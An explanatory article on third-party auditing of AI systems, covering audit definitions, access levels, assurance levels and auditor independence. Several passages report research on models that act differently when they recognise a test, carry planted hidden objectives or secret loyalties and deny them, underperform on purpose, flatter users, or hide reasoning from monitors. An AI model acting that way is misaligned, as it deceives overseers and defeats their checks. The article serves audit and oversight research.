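# Third-party auditing of AI systems

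## What counts as a third-party audit

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether an AI system or the company behind it meets a stated claim or standard. The practice borrows from older kinds of auditing, in which accountants examine company books, inspectors visit food plants and laboratories test toys, so that people who cannot check for themselves have something to rely on. Research on auditing AI grew quickly from around 2014, and the early work dealt mostly with narrow systems, such as tools that sort job applications, rank search results or read medical scans. The idea has since spread to large language models, which produce text and can serve many purposes, and to frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable.

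### Claim, evidence, conclusion

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as systematically and independently gathering and evaluating evidence about the actions or properties of a system, organisation or process, then communicating the result to stakeholders. A definition from the engineering body IEEE, quoted in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), adds that the auditor compares the evidence with regulations, standards, plans, specifications or similar criteria. Together, these definitions give an audit three parts, which are a claim or standard, evidence that bears on it, and a reported conclusion. For example, if a vendor says its hiring software recommends men and women at similar rates, an auditor has to define "similar", obtain the software's recommendations for a suitable set of applicants, and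 report whether the claim holds.

The standard is the easiest part of an audit to leave out. Mökander and colleagues allow "risk audits", in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system might go wrong, because they think the rules for language models are too immature for a compliance check to be enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter and requires an external audit to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. The two positions are compatible if a risk auditor says at the start what would count as adequate control of a risk. Otherwise the auditor produces findings without a test that the company could fail.

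A model evaluation, by contrast, can measure what a model can do or tends to do without judging whether that is good enough. TruthfulQA, for instance, tests a language model with 817 questions across 38 subject areas and produces a percentage score. Whether 70 percent is good enough for a medical helpline is a separate judgment, and a score on general questions may not carry over to medicine. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. It can reveal a dangerous failure, but finding none may mean only that the attackers lacked skill or time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a systematic kind of assessment that can draw on such tests to provide assurance.

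An impact assessment covers a system's possible effects on people and society more broadly than an audit does. The organisation under assessment usually runs it, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight*, and it includes trade-offs and open questions that an audit would leave aside. The two can overlap, though. One of their examples of a third-party audit is work they describe as a human rights impact assessment, done by Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to examine its entry into Myanmar. A report's title is a poor guide to whether it contains a standard, evidence and a conclusion.

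### Whose auditor?

Audits are conventionally classified by who performs them. In Raji, Xu and colleagues' scheme, a first-party audit is one a company performs on its own products, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty, or someone it hires, examines the product, typically to check that the contract's terms are met. For example, a city buying face recognition software might test it for bias. In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly independent" body engaged for the purpose examines the product, usually against standards set beforehand. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

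Raji, Xu and colleagues also separate internal from external oversight, according to whether the overseer has a direct employment or contractual tie to the company. By this definition, an audit by a consultant whom the company pays to examine its own product is internal, though many people would call it third-party because the consultant is neither the company nor its customer. A company that pays for an audit can also gain control over what the public hears about it. As an example, Raji, Xu and colleagues point to the "conflicted reporting" of an audit that the consulting firm ORCAA did for HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools.

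Other papers define these terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls hired contractors, including the big accounting firms, second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired outsider an "external" auditor, which is nearly the opposite of how Raji, Xu and colleagues use the word. It defines third parties as outsiders the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits.

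Nobody invited *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which makes it a hard case for a different reason. The study tested three commercial products that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. This is a different task from face recognition, which identifies who someone is, though people often describe the study that way. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing test set and 86.2 percent of another, so a product could score well overall while failing on darker faces. The researchers therefore built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

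In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran a second test with the same portraits. They found that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had all released new versions within seven months of the first study, cutting errors on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not targeted, misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 percent of those women. Five companies are too few to prove that publicity caused the improvements, but the pattern suggests it did.

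Whether Gender Shades was an audit depends on the definition. Buolamwini and Gebru list "Algorithmic Audit" among their keywords, and they offer evidence and a published conclusion. They chose the standard themselves, roughly equal accuracy across groups, and the companies had not agreed to it. Raji, Xu and colleagues write that oversight by academics, journalists and non-profits is "not conventionally considered audits per se", but they refer to the "Gender Shades audit" elsewhere in the same paper. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* follows the convention, since it requires formal access to the system.

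| Scheme | Consultant hired by the company | Gender Shades |
|---|---|---|
| Raji, Xu and colleagues, by party | Third-party to some, disputed by others | Oversight, conventionally not an audit |
| Raji, Xu and colleagues, internal or external | Internal | External |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second-party | Third-party |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External | Third-party |
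| *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* | External audit, given formal access | Not an audit |

The word "external" in the second row needs a qualification because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product was one of the three tested. A broad usage, in which a third party is any body meant to be independent of both the company and its contractual counterparty, can cover both cases. That usage is safe only if each audit is described with who hired and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, and who decided what to publish. Gender Shades could establish error rates on a fixed set of portraits, but not what the companies had known or tested before they sold the products, because that information was internal to the companies.

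### An audit from the inside: SMACTR

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit procedure for people with inside access. They argued that outside audits tend to come after a product has already harmed people, and that they reach only the outputs, since companies often guard training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Employees can examine all of this before launch, when the company can still drop the product. The procedure, SMACTR, is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper applies it to two invented clients, one that wants software to screen for child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

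Scoping sets the purpose of the audit. The product team provides its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, so an impact assessment can be one document within an audit. The potential harm varies by system. A photo booth poses little risk beyond inconvenience and exclusion, while a bad tool for screening child abuse reports can leave a child in danger or break up a family that could have recovered.

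In the mapping stage, before running any tests, the auditors draw up a stakeholder map of who took part and a map of the development process. They review the file of past design decisions and interview engineers, writing up what they learn as a field study. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and ranks them for later testing. For the photo booth, the list includes possible failures involving autistic people and people from cultures with different smiling habits.

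Next, in artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of the records that development should have produced. The two most important are the model card, which states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The smile detector's datasheet would show that 77.8 percent of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under. If a record is missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write it.

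Testing produces the results of attempts to provoke the listed failures and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles from the first stage. They agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks, collect the audit records in a design history file, and condense them into a summary report. The photo booth might go ahead with a retrained model and an opt-in screen, while the abuse screener might be paused or cancelled at this stage.

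An outside auditor can use SMACTR as a list of documents to request. Raji, Smart and colleagues expected internal audits to leave material that third parties could examine. A missing model card, or a risk chart that nobody revised after testing, is also evidence about the developer. The outside auditor should be more cautious about adopting SMACTR's standard, because it measures a product against the company's own principles and relies on records that its employees wrote. Raji, Smart and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. Two years later, Raji, Xu and colleagues cited an example from Google itself, which they wrote had dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models.

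### Three layers for a general-purpose model

SMACTR suits a product with a known purpose, but a language model has no single purpose when its developer finishes training it. Other companies later turn it into products such as a translator, a coding assistant or a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Mökander and colleagues therefore propose three connected audits, each involving independent outsiders: a governance audit of the developer, a model audit after initial training and before release, and application audits of the products that other companies build.

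The governance auditor examines the developer's organisation. The auditor reviews whether its management and quality control could catch risks specific to language models, documents how the model was developed, and establishes who is responsible for what. For a model used to rank job applicants, the auditor would ask whether the developer's licence allows that use, what records exist of the training text, and who in the company handles complaints that the model marks down foreign names. The auditor needs access to staff, premises and internal documents. The full report goes to the developer's managers and directors and usually stays private, though regulators and downstream firms may receive parts of it.

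The model audit examines the model independently of any particular product. Mökander and colleagues suggest assessing at least four properties: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. For a model that might be used to process CVs, auditors could test unusual formats and applicants unlike those in the training text, try to extract personal details the model has memorised, and count how often it includes invented qualifications in its summaries. They need access to the model and its training data. They cannot determine whether a difference in rankings is unjust discrimination, because that depends on the context and the jurisdiction.

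An application audit examines a finished product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. It checks whether the tool's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer intended, and it assesses the tool's impact. To assess impact, auditors might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, compare how often the tool shortlists each group, and keep monitoring after employers start to use it. Often they need only public information and the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. New York City's hiring-tool law requires independent audits at this level.

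Each audit produces information that the others can use. If the model auditors report that the model misreads CVs in non-standard English, the application auditor knows to check whether the software firm has allowed for it. If the tool's logs later show that it ranks applicants with career breaks lower, those logs should go back to the developer, which can retrain the model or amend its model card. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a working route for such feedback, since otherwise the logs may not reach anyone. If nobody audits the model, every firm that builds on it has to discover the same flaw for itself.

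Mökander and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their scheme. A metric may not measure what its name suggests, a problem researchers call construct validity, and some standards conflict. One definition of fairness requires a hiring tool to shortlist equal shares of each group, while another requires that no applicant's result would change if that person had belonged to a different group. They regard the two as mutually exclusive, so someone has to choose between them, and the audit does not determine which to use. They leave open who should conduct the audits, since the institutions to support them had not yet emerged. They want auditors to work closely with developers, but they accept that this raises doubts about the auditors' independence. Audits also cannot address some harms. A model that works exactly as promised may still put translators and copywriters out of work. Finally,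 the scheme depends on there being few developers. Open models that many people modify, or models personalised to each user, would be harder to audit in any standard way.

### The company as the unit of audit

An audit can be accurate about the system examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for auditing a frontier developer as a whole. They describe four ways it arises.

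Portfolio blindness means assuming that a developer's most visible system represents all its systems. A developer also has older versions, special builds for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Its chatbot may be well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Configuration drift happens after the audit, when the developer connects a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to another model. The system in use is then no longer the one the auditor tested, even if the original model is unchanged.

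A system built from safe components is also not necessarily safe, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety and security. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm inside an agent, software that chains many actions together over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. In a boundary mismatch, a company protects its public service well but not its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor assessed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

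Under their proposal, a lead auditor would consider models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware is included partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may have a training run that the auditor does not know about. The auditor's conclusion would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence it deserves. The audit would cover only the developer, so the firm with the CV-ranking tool would still need its own.

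A scope this wide is expensive to audit and hard to define precisely. Raji, Xu and colleagues described this problem in audits of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. ESG covers global warming, labour practices, executive pay and more, so it is unclear exactly what the auditor is checking, and certificates risk becoming "cheap talk" that approves whatever a company already does. An audit of whether a developer is safe is far more exposed to this risk than an audit of whether a tool shortlists men and women at similar rates.

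Brundage and colleagues accept that costs rise with the level of assurance and that company-wide audits are hard to achieve in practice. They call for research into a standard method of combining separate findings into one picture of a company's risk. They limit the subject matter to deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They exclude economic upheaval. They also allow individual audits to be narrow, provided that the auditor puts the conclusions in the context of the whole company.

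An audit can be broad and still be sound. Financial auditors examine whole companies, but they have detailed accounting rules to work from, and frontier AI developers face few rules of that kind. Until that changes, a narrow audit that lists what it left out will often support a firmer conclusion than a broad one. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors were still working narrowly as of December 2025, mostly running one-off tests of models and paying little attention to how companies manage risk. They count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels.

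## What auditors need to see and test

To measure the error rates of three commercial products for Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a set of portraits and the ability to run them through those products. An auditor who wants to know whether a language model has a hidden dangerous ability, or whether its developer ignored a warning from its own staff, may have to look inside the model or read the company's files. Developers often resist giving this access, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because an auditor might find something embarrassing.

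### Four kinds of access

The argument for giving auditors more access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which also defined the terms for different levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs for the system and studies the outputs. For a tool that ranks job applicants, that means submitting CVs and reading the rankings. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

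White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the values it computes for a particular input) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documents, details of how customers use it, and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can have this access without access to the weights, or the reverse. For the CV tool, the files might show that the developer trained it on the decisions of recruiters in one country, or that employees had already noticed a problem with career breaks.

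Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have deeper kinds of access because outside tests sample only a little of a model's behaviour and serious faults can lie in the rest. They also argue that deeper access finds more of these faults and that developers can grant it without losing their secrets, though each of these four claims is open to objection.

### Outside tests sample little of a model's behaviour

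A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor makes assumptions about it.

Suppose a fault occurs at random once in 10,000 uses, and an auditor runs 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary use. The chance that all 3,000 miss the fault is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 percent. If people use the product a million times a day, the same fault causes about 100 failures daily. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If 3,000 tests find no fault, the auditor can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000.

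Auditors can run more tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that AI systems suit this approach because an auditor can query them repeatedly and the outputs are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Running 30,000 tests may be affordable for short questions with checkable answers, but long tasks can cost far more. In a recent hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, one model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

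Knowing where to look can help an auditor more than a bigger budget. Suppose a fault occurs only in one language, which accounts for 1 percent of uses, and appears in 1 of every 100 uses in that language. The overall rate is one in 10,000, but an auditor who tests only in that language has a 95 percent chance of finding the fault within about 300 tests. The auditor would probably learn which language to test from the developer's training data or internal test results. This is a reason to give auditors outside-the-box access even when the tests themselves are black-box.

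### Serious faults can lie in the rest

Ordinary tests can miss serious faults as well as trivial ones. Casper and colleagues worry about failures that typical test sets tend to miss, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so a fault that almost never appears in ordinary use may appear whenever an attacker wants it to. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw.

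Some models also behave differently when an input looks like a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on ordinary tests. When researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less likely to recognise a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. This was the developer's own experiment, and changing a model's internals may affect more than its awareness of tests, so the 8 percent figure is not an estimate of how often users would see such behaviour. Still, a perfect score on tests run without access to a model's internals can depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

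Many audits do not need to find rare faults. An auditor can use a large black-box sample to determine whether a hiring tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, because an error that affects one applicant in 10,000 will hardly change those rates. Deeper access matters more when a single failure could do serious harm or when someone has a motive to cause one.

### Does deeper access find more?

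White-box access, meaning access to a model's inner workings, should let auditors test it more thoroughly. With gradients, they can search for inputs that break the model far more efficiently than by trial and error, although this works less smoothly for text than for images. By fine-tuning the model, they can check whether it retains a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Without white-box access, an auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. With it, the auditor could check whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier could, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

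Companies have argued against giving auditors access to source code. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google wrote that there would "always be better methods," such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated, but researchers can test it by planting a fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had one side train a model to pursue a hidden objective while investigators with differing access and knowledge tried to work out what it was. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes this set-up as a blind game. Sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into features a person can interpret, could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.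 A game among a few teams can show that a method is able to find a planted objective, but not how often it would succeed, and it cannot easily separate the effect of access from the investigators' skill.

Later studies had mixed results. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box tests missed a secret loyalty they had planted unless the auditor already knew whom it served, but a check of the training data did flag it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that neither black-box tests nor simple ways of reading a model's internals could consistently distinguish models that underperform on purpose from ones that were just weak.

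A larger comparison was less favourable to white-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the most successful tool, a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

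Tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

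These results weaken the simple claim that deeper access is better. Part of the problem was the investigator agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues found could underuse a tool or fail to turn the tool's evidence into a correct guess. A skilled human team might do better with the same access. An auditor with white-box access can also use any black-box method, and so can choose whichever works. Even so, these experiments are stronger evidence for showing auditors the training data than for expecting much from today's tools for reading activations.

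Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, also cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says his team is working on them more urgently because developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, black-box methods may get worse before white-box methods are good enough to replace them.

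### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Every extra person or connection with access to an AI system gives thieves another way to break in, and a leak could harm the public as well as the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists lower risk as one advantage of black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through mediated access, in which the developer controls how they reach the sensitive material. In one version, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor submits analyses through a custom interface and receives the results. If the interface can run any white-box analysis but prevents the auditor from copying the weights, Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box" access. In another version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, build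 their tests on those, and submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a small interface for black-box audits. The auditor, an AI model called GPT-6 Astra, had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in medical prediction models. It could send code to a tool and get back the audited model's predictions, but it could not reach the weights, the files or the network. The tool limited each call to 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output, and kept its own details out of error messages so that they would not reveal the flaw. For two unflawed models, the researchers also loaded the weights into the tool, which turned a black-box audit into a white-box one. An interface to a frontier model would have to be a security boundary, but the researchers describe theirs only as a guard.

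A developer can also host auditors in a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and penalties, as they do in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive documents, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for that. The auditor would then need some reason to trust the summary.

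Casper and colleagues acknowledge gaps in these protections. Some harmless-looking results, such as certain products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They therefore want a process for adjudicating requests that developers contest. They also doubt whether, without outside legal structures, visiting auditors would have the same incentives as employees to follow the rules. But employees are also a risk, since competitors regularly hire them and may learn what they know.

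Mediated access is for invited auditors, and where no law requires an audit, the developer decides whom to invite. Uninvited researchers who try to break a public model may breach the company's terms of use and risk a closed account or a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect people who test systems in good faith. Researchers would have to follow established good practice to qualify, and the rules would have to ensure that someone is still liable when a test causes harm. A safe harbour could protect researchers doing a study like Gender Shades, but they would still see only the product's outputs.

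### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with access to all of one model's weights may still be taking the company's word for which other models exist, so access to a model does not settle how far to trust a conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to make such assumptions visible. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and also draws on evidence such as the company's use of computing power, its governance records and interviews with staff.

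| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor assesses | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of existing practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, more broadly | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
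| AAL-3 | Few assumptions that the auditor has not checked | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, one of the first audits to reach AAL-1, fits the top row. The review started from a document Anthropic wrote about its own models. An outsider in that position can find weak reasoning or missing evidence, but is less likely to discover a fact that the company left out.

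Ruling out deception is much harder than catching mistakes, because a dishonest company could prepare its records, staff and model for the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues want companies to start piloting AAL-3 methods before anyone needs to rely on them. They also want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, since an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

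### A government test of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a test of three OpenAI models. The test was much narrower than a company audit, but its results bear on a claim by OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, its label for models that cross a set threshold. It also considered the earlier GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

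The AI Security Institute tested AI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute wanted to find out whether models could break into such a network on their own when nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin reports that the institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

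Twelve runs are enough here because the claim is that the model can do something. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply, at 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 78 percent under the same conditions. As with red-teaming, 12 failures would have been much weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Treating the result as a verdict on OpenAI's safety as a whole would overgeneralize from it.

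The case also shows that the four access types don't cover which version of a model the auditor tests or which safeguards are active. The institute needed only black-box evidence, meaning the models' behaviour, but no member of the public could have repeated the test because it required a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. The institute ran that version from 10 to 13 November, before the launch. An audit report therefore has to state the version and the active safeguards, as well as how much of the model the auditor could see.

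## Who chooses, pays and oversees the auditor

An auditor can have all the access it needs and still have reasons to soften its report, even if it is called "independent". Raji, Xu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, counted auditors as independent even though the audited platform would choose and pay them.

A company's relationship with its auditor can compromise the audit. A company that selects its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and a company that pays the fee can switch auditors after a harsh report. The auditor may also sell the company other services, or hope to. After years of working together, the auditor may trust the company's staff too much. Even if the auditor is honest, the company may limit the audit to harmless questions or restrict who sees the results.

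The best-known case of an auditor with other business at stake is Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji, Xu and colleagues also cite a study which found that private car-emissions testing stations were more likely to pass cars that broke the standard if they had more chances to sell motorists other services. A firm would face a similar temptation if it audited an AI developer's safeguards while selling the developer red-teaming or compliance advice.

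### Five design features

Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as company accounts, nursing homes, organic food and children's toys, and sorted the differences into five design features.

| Feature | What the designers of the system decide | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Which systems auditors examine, and what question they answer | Asking whether an advertising platform breaks specific provisions of the Fair Housing Act, instead of "Is there bias?" |
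| Auditor independence | Who selects and pays auditors, how long they stay, and what else they may sell | Banning auditors from selling other services to a developer they audit |
| Auditor privileges | What auditors may see, and how the law protects them from retaliation | Shielding researchers from lawsuits when they collect data from a platform |
| Professional standards | What training, methods and accreditation auditors need | Withdrawing credentials from an auditor who sells a developer's secrets to a competitor |
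| Action after the audit | Who sees the results, and who has to act on them | Keeping a register of audit summaries |

An audit system can do well on one feature and still fail because of another. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that access may matter only if the auditor is also independent. They argue that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" (a self-audit) if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

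This claim comes from comparing institutions, not from measuring the effect directly. A hired outsider does have a reputation with other clients, which an employee may lack. But evidence from India suggests that auditing can fail badly even when the auditee has much less control than this.

### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report in a fixed format to the plant and the state regulator.

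The system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

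The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 as they were. The reform combined four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
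- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year only, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as above the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the re-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors put 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the re-checks put 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

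The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the reform than at the others. The improvement therefore did not depend on better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than from the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, reports a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

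The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

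Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. They argue that the changes supported one another. An auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately if there were no re-checks, and would still gain from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not assigned. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that this change had some effect of its own. But this comparison was not randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time.

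Raji, Xu and colleagues say the trial showed that audits are more accurate when a common fund pays for them. But the trial tested central payment together with other changes, so the result can't be attributed to central payment alone. When Gujarat expanded the reform across the state in 2015, the regulator's software assigned auditors at random and plants paid a fixed fee. A company can therefore pay for its audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

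Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Among AI audits, those of hiring tools are the most similar to the pollution audits in Gujarat. A shortlisting rate is a number, like a pollution reading, and a second auditor can check it by running the same CVs through the same version of the tool. These re-checks could be more reliable than those in Gujarat, where pollution might change between visits.

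The comparison fits frontier developers less well because there are few of them, auditors need time to understand each one, and nobody can check a judgment about a company's safety management by repeating a measurement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit frontier audits. The lesson that applies best is that, under the old system, certified outsiders who used a set format and reported to a regulator still produced unreliable audits when the auditee hired them and nobody checked their work.

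### Payment and familiarity in other industries

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers to multinational companies. Auditors recorded an average of 5.9 violations when the supplier or its agent paid, 8 percent fewer than the 6.5 they recorded when the buyer paid. The study was not randomised, but it compared audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between suppliers cannot explain the gap.

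That gap seems small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. It may be small because the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and a buyer's reputation can suffer if a supplier mistreats its workers. Who controls the arrangement may matter more than who pays the auditor.

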